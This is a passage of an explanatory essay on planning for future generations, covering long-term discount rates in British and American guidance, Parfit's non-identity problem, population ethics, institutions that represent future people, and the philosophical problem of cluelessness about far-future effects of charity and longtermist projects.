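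Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010. Both calculations had added up pounds from different futures as though a pound were equally valuable in each. Suppose η is 1 and society's wealth grows at the same rate as the investment, so that people in the 7% future are 321 times as rich as those in the 1% future. An extra pound is then worth 1/321 as much to them, which makes the £868 as valuable as £2.70 in the poorer future. The £1 million benefit needs the same correction, and once the planner corrects both figures, Gollier's method also gives £185,000. Gollier and Weitzman concluded more generally that the rate declines towards its lowest possible value.

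The decline in the discount rate depends on the uncertainty lasting. If the rate were drawn afresh every year, with equal chances of 1% and 7%, high and low years would mostly cancel out and the effective rate would be about 3.9% however far ahead the planner looked. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, tested this using data on British consumption from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary ups and downs were too small and short-lived to lower the long-term rate much. The possibility that growth would settle at a different level for a long time justified a reduction of about 0.75 percentage points over a century.

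### What British and American officials use

The British guidance of February 2026 set a discount rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. For projects lasting more than 50 years, officials also had to repeat the calculation without pure time preference, which Stern's review had found ethically indefensible when a policy irreversibly takes wealth from later generations.

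Freeman and Groom reviewed these rates for the Treasury in June. They kept δ at 0.5%, lowered expected growth from 2% to 1.5% and raised η from 1 to 1.25. They then subtracted 0.5% for rare economic disasters, since the prospect of a poorer future is a reason to save more:

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

They rounded this up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. They then added 1% because most public projects pay off best when society is already doing well. The old formula also contained an extra 1%, but that was an allowance for catastrophe, which combined the risks of extinction, individual death and obsolescence without specifying how much each contributed. If all of it had been extinction risk, the formula would have implied that humanity had only a 37% chance of surviving the century.

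Some projects, such as preparations for a pandemic, help people most in the worst times, unlike an ordinary project, which yields more when the economy is doing well. Freeman and Groom therefore recommend a starting discount rate of only 1.5% for these protective projects. The lower rate greatly increases the present value of benefits that arrive a century from now.

| Rates | Value today of £1 million in a century |
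|---|---|
| British guidance of February 2026 | £51,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, ordinary projects | £78,000 |
| Freeman and Groom, protection against disasters | £339,000 |
| Constant 2% | £138,000 |
| Constant 3% | £52,000 |
| Constant 7% | £1,150 |

The government has cut the headline rate to 3%, as the University of York (2026) reported in November. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, so they may not have adopted the whole schedule. Freeman and Groom also wanted officials to publish the undiscounted benefits for each period instead of repeating the calculation without pure time preference. People could then discuss fairness between generations separately. They would drop standard rates beyond 125 years, because tiny changes in the rate then greatly change the result.

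American guidance has moved the other way. In 2023 the White House budget office adopted a central discount rate of 2%. Pizer and Prest (2025), in *Circular A-4*, attribute the change to lower interest rates and advances in research. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered the office to withdraw that guidance and restore the 2003 version. That version requires agencies to assess regulations at both 3% and 7%, and lets them add a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations. In April 2025 Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* restored the 1992 guidance on federal programmes, which has a standard rate of 7%.

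The 7% figure is an estimate of what private capital earns, while the British rate is based on the welfare of society. The Council of Economic Advisers (2017), which advises the president, had already concluded that the evidence generally supported lower American rates. A US official who applies 7% to a benefit a century away will give it about a seventieth of the weight that Freeman and Groom would for an ordinary project, a gap that findings about the project itself could not easily offset.

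### Depletion and the non-identity problem

Discounting assumes that planners know whose benefits they are weighing, at least in the sense that some people will do better or worse. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit showed that a policy also changes who those people are. He imagined a community choosing between conserving its resources and depleting them. Depletion would raise living standards slightly for a couple of centuries and then make them much lower for a long time. Choosing depletion seems clearly wrong, but it is hard to identify anyone it harms.

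Everyone comes from a particular egg and sperm, so if someone's parents had conceived even a month later, they would have had a different child. A large policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Suppose it changes who is born in 10% of the first generation. If couples form at random, only 81% (0.9²) of the next generation have two parents who would exist with or without the policy. Squaring the share for each later generation gives 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%, the last for the sixth generation, born about 150 years after the first. The real share would fall faster, because parents who exist in both cases may never meet or may have children at other times.

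By the time depletion lowers living standards, practically nobody alive would have existed if the community had conserved. If their lives are still worth living, they can't complain that depletion made them worse off, because they would otherwise never have existed. So if an act is wrong only when it makes somebody worse off, depletion wrongs none of them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and their different answers to it lead to different kinds of plan.

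Parfit's answer was that it makes no difference who the people are. If the same number of people will live under either policy, the outcome is worse when those who live have worse lives than the people who would have lived instead. A planner who agrees can compare the two populations and choose conservation. Cost-benefit analysis already works this way, since it adds up benefits without checking whether the same people receive them. But the principle doesn't cover policies that change how many people live. For those, the planner needs a view on the value of adding people.

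Other philosophers deny that harming someone requires making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman argue, in different ways, that causing someone to suffer pain, illness or early death harms them even if they would not otherwise have existed. A related view is that everyone has a right to certain minimum conditions, and that people today violate this right if they knowingly create a world where those born later can't have them. Both views suggest that a planner should set fixed standards, such as safe water and a limit on radiation exposure, and not trade them away for larger benefits now. Both explain why leaving leaking nuclear waste is wrong, but neither clearly implies that depleting resources is wrong if it leaves people poorer but still comfortable. The first view also makes it hard to explain why having a child isn't always a harm,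 since every life includes some pain.

A planner could also think of herself as a trustee for whoever turns out to live in the town. Caspar Hare compares this role to that of a safety official, whose job is to make things better for accident victims, whoever they may be. This view fits how public offices work and favours conservation. Critics ask why making things better for "the residents of 2200" should matter morally if no actual resident is better off.

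A few philosophers, including David Boonin, accept the conclusion that depletion wrongs nobody in later centuries. A planner who followed them would mainly protect people already alive, including some of today's babies who will still be alive in 2110. But she would have no reason to contain waste that will start leaking in 300 years, and most people find that conclusion harder to believe than any of the premises that lead to it.

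### Is it good to add people?

Policies on housing, health and childcare change the size of later populations, and an existential catastrophe would prevent those populations from existing at all. On the total view, a world is better the more wellbeing it contains, so extra people with good lives improve it. Parfit pointed out that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would then count as better than a smaller, much happier one, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of 1,000 billion, while 2,000 billion people with a wellbeing of 1 each have twice that. Ranking worlds by average wellbeing avoids this conclusion, but then adding a happy person makes the world worse if she is slightly less happy than everyone else.

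Many people think instead that adding a person is neither good nor bad in itself. John Broome has shown that this view is hard to make consistent. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a wellbeing of 50, or the same child with a wellbeing of 70. If each of the last two options is exactly as good as having no child, they must be as good as each other, yet 70 is plainly better than 50. Defenders can reply that worlds with and without the child are not comparable, but then a planner can't always rank her options.

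The disagreement matters most for extinction. On the total view, the greatest loss would be all the good lives that never happened, while on the neutral view it would be the deaths of people now living and the end of what they care about. Planners can often act without settling the disagreement. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of sudden extinction by one percentage point would prevent 80 million deaths on average, which is enough to justify a very large effort on either view. The two views support different choices when a precaution would burden living people more than it would benefit them.

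### Who speaks for future people?

Even a planner who has chosen a discount rate and an answer to Parfit works for people who vote now. Researchers in Japan, led by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, have asked some people alive today to speak for later generations. In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, groups of three chose between a larger payment and a smaller one that left more for the groups after them. About 28% of ordinary groups chose the smaller payment, compared with about 60% of groups in which one member was told to represent the later groups.

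The town of Yahaba used the idea in real planning in 2015. Some groups of residents discussed the town's future as themselves, and others as imagined residents of 2060. Those speaking as themselves concentrated on existing problems, such as care for the elderly, while those imagining themselves in 2060 were more willing to favour slow and difficult projects. These results show that taking on the role changes what people choose, though some participants may have done what they thought the organisers wanted. They can't show that the choices match what people in 2060 will want, and a game played for small sums is weak evidence about a costly tax.

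In Wales, a 2015 act requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise and review them. The bodies must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations, but the commissioner can't overrule them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway around Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. It is hard to tell how much her opposition mattered, because the First Minister also gave the cost, well over £1 billion, as one of his reasons. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales found that the act had made a difference but hadn't produced the intended system-wide change.

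In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ordered parliament to set out how emissions would fall after 2030. The existing climate law required a 55% cut by 2030, compared with 1990, but contained too little detail about later years. Government advisers had estimated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards as its share of a global limit. The law would have left less than 1 billion tonnes of that for the years after 2030, and the court held that this would force severe restrictions on freedom later. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

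The ruling avoided the non-identity problem because the people whose rights the court upheld were already alive, many of them young. The judges also held that the constitution obliges the state to protect the environment for future generations, but they did not hold that unborn people have enforceable rights. A court can use the same reasoning only where the harm will reach somebody who can already bring a case. Parliament can also change how it pursues the targets, and in 2024 it loosened the yearly limits for individual sectors, such as transport.

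United Nations member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. They promised to consider later generations in their decisions, but the declaration is not legally binding and gives nobody the right to complain on behalf of the unborn. It only takes note of a proposal for a special envoy. In the session that begins in September 2028, the General Assembly will review what governments have done to implement the declaration.

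## Can effects in the far future guide a choice at all?

Speaking for future people helps them only if somebody can tell which acts will make their lives better. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that nobody can tell this for most acts, because people foresee only a tiny part of an act's effects. He meant this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. But Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so other theories face the problem too.

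### Small acts and who is born

Lenman's argument starts from the same fact as the non-identity problem, that small changes in timing affect which child a couple conceives. Greaves imagines someone who helps an old woman across the road. On their way home, both of them delay other people by a few seconds, and some of those people will conceive a different child from the one they would have had. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of helping the woman.

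In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a priest who said he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys. If the story is true, a brave act with one obvious benefit led to millions of deaths, and so did every trivial event that brought Kühberger to the river that day.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out the argument using the Holocaust, which also changed who was born afterwards, with effects that nobody can trace. If right and wrong depend on an act's actual consequences, the argument goes, nobody can know that Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But everybody does know this, so consequentialism must be false.

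The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that an act's effects die away over time, as ripples do on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. Others have suggested that the good and bad effects will cancel out. Some will, but rarely all of them. Suppose helping the woman has a foreseeable benefit of 1 and 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1. The total of the unforeseeable effects will typically be around

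√10,000 = 100

away from zero. The chance that it is negative enough to outweigh the foreseeable benefit is 49.6%, so the helper has almost no idea whether history will go better because of what she did.

### Simple and complex cases

Greaves argues that the helper still has a good reason to act, because she can go by expected value. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If the helper gives the two stories equal probability, they cancel out when she compares the expected values of helping and not helping. In the example, each of the 10,000 unknown effects has an expected value of zero, so the expected value of helping is higher by 1. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, an online essay, likewise argues that high stakes that nobody can foresee don't undermine ordinary judgments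 of expected value.

Lenman rejects this reply because it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours one over another. The principle can give contradictory answers. Someone waiting for a friend to take a book from a shelf might give red a probability of 1/2, because the book is either red or not, or 1/10, because she can think of ten colours. Greaves agrees that the principle fails as a general rule but thinks that some narrower version must be right. Doctors interpret medical trials with statistics that often start from similar neutral assumptions, so someone who rejected all such reasoning would have little basis for following their advice. The two stories about the dictator are exact mirror images, so equal odds are easy to defend there. In *Clues for consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) also argues that Lenman is too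 pessimistic, on the statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others.

Greaves thinks the problem is real in what she calls complex cases, where people have specific reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects but no clear way to weigh them. One example is donating to buy bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving children may increase the population, but parents have fewer children when they expect them to survive, and studies disagree about whether this fully offsets the lives saved. A larger population may damage the environment, but it may also produce more inventions. Foreign donations may weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves.

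None of these considerations has an exact counterpart on the other side, so the donor can't assume they cancel out. Inconclusive arguments on both sides don't by themselves make a claim 50% likely.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make simple cases a problem too. The line is hard to draw. An old woman who gets home safely may help to raise her grandchildren and may also need expensive care, so there are some specific reasons both for and against even helping her. Greaves notes that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure as the malaria case, yet most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. She leaves open whether donors worry too much or something else explains their unease.

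### The maximality rule

Someone in a complex case may think that no single probability distribution is justified and use a set of them instead. She then needs a rule for choosing. The maximality rule permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

Suppose a foundation can pay for a clinic or a theatre. The clinic would do 10 units more good over the next fifty years. But it might also lead to 20 units of harm in later centuries that the theatre would not cause. If p is the probability of that harm, the clinic's advantage in expected value is

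10 − 20p.

The foundation's advisers think the evidence allows any value of p from 10% to 75%. The clinic is better by 8 at 10% and worse by 5 at 75%, so the rule permits both options and gives the foundation no basis for choosing between them.

This is not a tie, because a small improvement would break a tie. If the clinic did 2 more units of good, the difference would run from −3 to +10, and the rule would still permit both. The clinic would have to do more than 5 extra units of good for the rule to exclude the theatre. The rule would also exclude the theatre if the range of probabilities were narrower, with p no higher than 45%, because the clinic would then be better by at least 1.

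The foundation could instead follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, compare the worst expected result of each option, and choose the theatre. Mogensen objects that people who follow this rule must act as though the most pessimistic estimate were correct. He thinks that such pessimism may be rational, but that people surely don't have to be this pessimistic to be rational.

The maximality rule can allow someone to turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose the foundation's director is offered two bets, one after the other. The first pays $15 if the harm doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if the harm happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But the first bet's expected value ranges from −$3.75 to +$12.50, and the second's from −$7.50 to +$8.75, so the rule allows her to refuse each in turn. The philosopher Adam Elga used bets like these to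 argue against imprecise probabilities. The director can avoid the problem by choosing a plan for both bets at the start, since taking both is better than taking neither at every probability.

### Ranking charities by their long-run effects

Mogensen used the maximality rule to challenge effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. He compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with Make-A-Wish, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. In 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on an average wish. If only these direct effects count, the malaria charity is a much better choice.

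But the direct effects may be a tiny part of the total. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If their lives are good and every life counts equally, changing the chance of extinction by one in 10¹⁶ matters as much as saving or losing one child's life. A donation that affects population, economic growth and technology could easily change the risk by more than that, in either direction.

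Mogensen argues that a reasonable set of probabilities will therefore include some under which Make-A-Wish does more good, so the rule permits giving to either charity. He suspects that effective altruists are right to rank Make-A-Wish lower, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports this ranking, gives full weight to long-run effects and accounts for how little people know about them.

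He can't prove that the set must be so wide, because philosophers have no accepted method for deriving a set of probabilities from evidence. His case rests on the intuition that the evidence is very weak. It also depends on which other options the donor has. If the main worry about nets is population growth, for example, paying for family planning might be better than either charity. Suppose the donor has only two probability distributions in mind, with these expected benefits:

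| Donation | If nets probably help later generations | If nets probably harm them |
|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 |
| Family planning | 0 | 10 |
| A child's wish | 4 | 4 |

The wish is not the best option in either column, but neither of the others beats it in both, so the maximality rule permits it. If the donor can split her money equally between nets and family planning, she gets 5 in both columns and the rule forbids the wish. Mogensen doubts that donors have a reliable remedy for every possible harm, since many sensible projects turn out to do nothing or make things worse.

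He is also sceptical about projects designed to improve the far future, because nobody can wait to see whether they have changed the course of civilisation. GiveWell, by contrast, can check whether bed nets prevent malaria.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Unawareness makes cluelessness worse. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that people can't conceive of many of the futures that matter to their choices. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give the example of people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without considering what science could achieve.

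Like the student choosing a career, the foundation could add "something else" to its list of possibilities. Suppose it gives this a probability of 20%, and thinks that in those cases the clinic could be anywhere from 100 units worse than the theatre to 100 units better. The clinic's expected advantage then runs from

0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−100) = −24

to

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 100 = 26.4.

Most of this range comes from the possibilities that nobody has described, and the figures of 20% and 100 are guesses. In work on scientific theories, the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn have suggested assigning neither a probability nor a range of probabilities to such a catch-all. Without either, the maximality rule could not compare the two options.

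Greaves and MacAskill reply that unawareness is like any other lack of information. Learning more might change a decision, but people can only act on what they know now. That is true, but it doesn't tell the foundation what value to give the catch-all. The foundation can't default to zero, because it has specific reasons to think the value is negative and others to think it is positive. New technologies have often done unexpected harm, which suggests that the unknown effects of acting are mostly bad. But people may notice reasons against acting more readily than reasons for it, in which case the considerations they have missed would mostly favour action.

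DiGiovanni's 2026 summary, also called *Cluelessness*, divides the argument into three premises. First, to prefer one act to another for everyone's sake, a person must expect it to have better total consequences. Second, she can't expect this if her understanding of the possible consequences is too coarse. Third, people's understanding is that coarse for any pair of acts. The conclusion is that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on these grounds.

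Critics have challenged both the first premise and the last. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) notes that the premise is about what a better-informed judge would conclude, and argues that people can sometimes work this out indirectly. For example, a patient may know which of two drugs is better without knowing everything they do to her body. She can rely on trials in which other patients took them, but nobody has seen how similar choices turned out over a million years. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) uses invented cases to argue that the most radical version of the last premise is implausible. These cases show that cluelessness isn't inevitable, but they don't show that real donors can avoid it.

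The argument applies to people who care about all the consequences of their acts. A town that wants to prevent floods for a hundred years has a narrower goal and plenty of evidence about how well flood walls work.

### How fast does influence fade?

Some effects on the far future may be easier to foresee because they lead to a state that lasts. Extinction is the clearest example. If humanity dies out, it will not come back, even if the details of history are unpredictable. Defenders of longtermism, the view that what matters most about people's acts is their effect on the far future, often rely on such cases.

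Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, built two models to find out whether an effort to prevent extinction would still matter if its influence faded over time. The effort has a small probability, p, of preventing extinction within the next thousand years. After that, there is a constant yearly chance, r, that some other event removes the difference it made. Another disaster might destroy humanity anyway, for instance. In the model where humanity stays on Earth and each year of survival is worth v, the expected long-run benefit is roughly

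pv/r.

As an illustration, suppose v is 10 billion years of good life and a £1 million project has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction. The expected benefit is one year of life for each year that the project's influence lasts. If the same money would provide 10,000 years of life by preventing malaria, the long-run project is better only if r is below 1 in 10,000 a year.

In Tarsney's other model, humanity settles other star systems. If it spreads at a constant speed, the volume it occupies, and so the value at stake, grows with the cube of time. The expected benefit is then proportional to 1/r⁴, so halving r makes the project 16 times as valuable instead of twice as valuable. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism about how easily people can reduce the risk, how fast they could travel between stars, and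 how many future lives there could be.

He finds that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities of enormous gains, but that on some plausible views about the world it depends heavily on those probabilities. In the Earth-only illustration, if there is a 99% chance that r is 1 in 1,000 and a 1% chance that it is 1 in 10 million, the project's expected benefit is about 101,000 years of life. This is ten times that of preventing malaria, but 99% of it comes from the less likely value of r. With space settlement, a much smaller probability could contribute as large a share. Beckstead and Thomas's paradox raises the question of whether anyone should rely on such a probability.

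### Can people tell which efforts will help?

Tarsney's formula needs a value for p, but we may not even know whether p is positive. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) cites examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich of efforts that could backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens could help prevent a pandemic, but could also help someone make a weapon. Suppose a project has a 3 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction, and a chance of causing it that could be anywhere from 1 to 4 in 10 billion. Its net effect on the chance of survival then ranges from +2 to −1 in 10 billion, so the maximality rule permits either funding it or not.

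Greaves and MacAskill think the uncertainty is smaller than this. They doubt that any reasonable set of probability estimates would include one that implies work to reduce the risk from AI saves only one life per $100,000 spent. Kollin and colleagues call that confidence unjustified because the routes from a donation to survival are so complicated.

David Thorstad accepts that the far future should guide some decisions but argues that such decisions are rare. The probability of large effects usually falls quickly as people look further ahead, and the possible good and bad effects tend to offset each other. People are also often unaware of the options that would do most for the far future. Tracking asteroids is one of the better candidates for a decision guided by the far future, since astronomers can measure the danger. Few decisions by a school board or a town council have a comparable link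 to human survival.

### Is a long future worth having?

Even a project that is certain to make extinction less likely does good in the long run only if the future is worth having. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) questions whether anyone can know that it will be. People live longer than they used to and care about a wider circle of others, which suggests that the future will be good. But people who calculate its value often assume that the average life will remain clearly good for 100 million years or more, while forecasts in many fields become unreliable within decades. The calculations may also leave out other beings that can suffer, such as animals.

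Greaves and MacAskill calculate that if 10¹⁴ people with good lives are still to come, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. Suppose instead that the future is equally likely to be very good or equally bad. Its expected value is then zero, and the same reduction is worth only the deaths it would prevent among people now living, which is

8 billion × 1/100 million = 80.

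On such an assumption, *Axiological Cluelessness* finds reducing existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities.

The result depends heavily on the odds. If a good future has a 51% chance and an equally bad one 49%, the long-run benefit is 20,000 lives. If the evidence allows any chance of a good future from 45% to 55%, the benefit ranges from about −100,000 to +100,000 lives. The even odds come from the principle of indifference, but this looks like a complex case by Greaves's standard, because there are specific reasons for hope and for fear. A range of odds is therefore easier to defend than exactly 50%, but it leaves donors without guidance.

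This doubt doesn't affect the case for preventing extinction to save people now living.

### What can clueless people do?

Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, recommend rules of thumb. Like Thoma, they separate what makes a choice good from how a person reaches it. Someone who can't work out the long-run effects of her choice may be deciding sensibly if she ignores them, since she might study them for years and learn nothing. Robust satisficing is a more elaborate rule for deciding without exact probabilities.

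This is a good answer to the worry that cluelessness should leave people paralysed, but it doesn't show that the rules lead to better long-run results. Nobody can test a rule for charitable giving against the next ten thousand years the way DeMiguel and colleagues tested the equal split against decades of share prices.

Kollin and colleagues propose that people set aside effects they are clueless about. In their version of Mogensen's example, nets give one child a benefit of 10, and a wish gives another child a benefit of 1. Later generations gain 50 if resources last and lose 100 if resources run out. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish and between 30% and 80% if she pays for nets. The expected value is therefore 6 for the wish and between −60 and +15 for nets, so the maximality rule permits either choice. If the donor leaves out later generations, nets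 are better because their benefit is 10 and the wish's is 1.

Setting people aside one at a time can lead the donor to choose the worse plan. Suppose plan A gives Ann 1 and gives 10 to either Ben or Cara, while plan B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cara plan A would leave out. Nobody knows which of the two each plan would benefit. The donor can't tell which plan is better for Ben or for Cara, so she sets both of them aside and chooses plan A for Ann's sake. Yet plan B is certain to have the higher total, 20 to 11. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version in which the donor looks for the largest groups for which she can compare the plans. Here that group is all three people, so she chooses plan B.

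Both versions can also rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison may leave out different people. Someone who followed such a ranking one step at a time could trade her way to something worse than she started with. Kollin and colleagues show how to prevent this by applying the method to whole sequences of choices, though they suspect that their solution sometimes fails to recommend gathering useful information. The deeper objection is that the method ignores effects that may matter most, so its reason for choosing nets is not a reason to believe that they will make history go better.

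Keeping options open lets people decide later, but this helps only if they learn something relevant to the choice in the meantime. The coastal town benefited from waiting only because it would learn whether it needed a flood defence. A donor who waits fifty years will know more about how nets affect population, but may be no closer to knowing how they affect the next million years. Preventing extinction is often presented as the best way to keep humanity's options open, but it is good for the long run only if later generations will use those options well and the attempt doesn't backfire.

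The donor could also save her money for better-informed successors. If £1,000 grows by 2% a year after inflation, it will be worth about £7,200 in a century. With a 1% chance each year that war, theft or mismanagement destroys the fund, the expected amount falls to about £2,650. If that chance is 3%, it falls to about £340, so waiting makes sense only if the successors can do about three times as much good with each pound. Such funds can last, since the money Benjamin Franklin left to Boston and Philadelphia grew for two centuries, but one famous success is little evidence of how often they do.

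A donor who saves her money doesn't have to pick a project now. She only has to expect that her successors will choose better than she would. But they will be clueless about their own far future, and a larger fund also lets them make larger mistakes. Someone who doubts that humanity's survival would be good in the long run has much the same reason to doubt that making later generations richer would be good.
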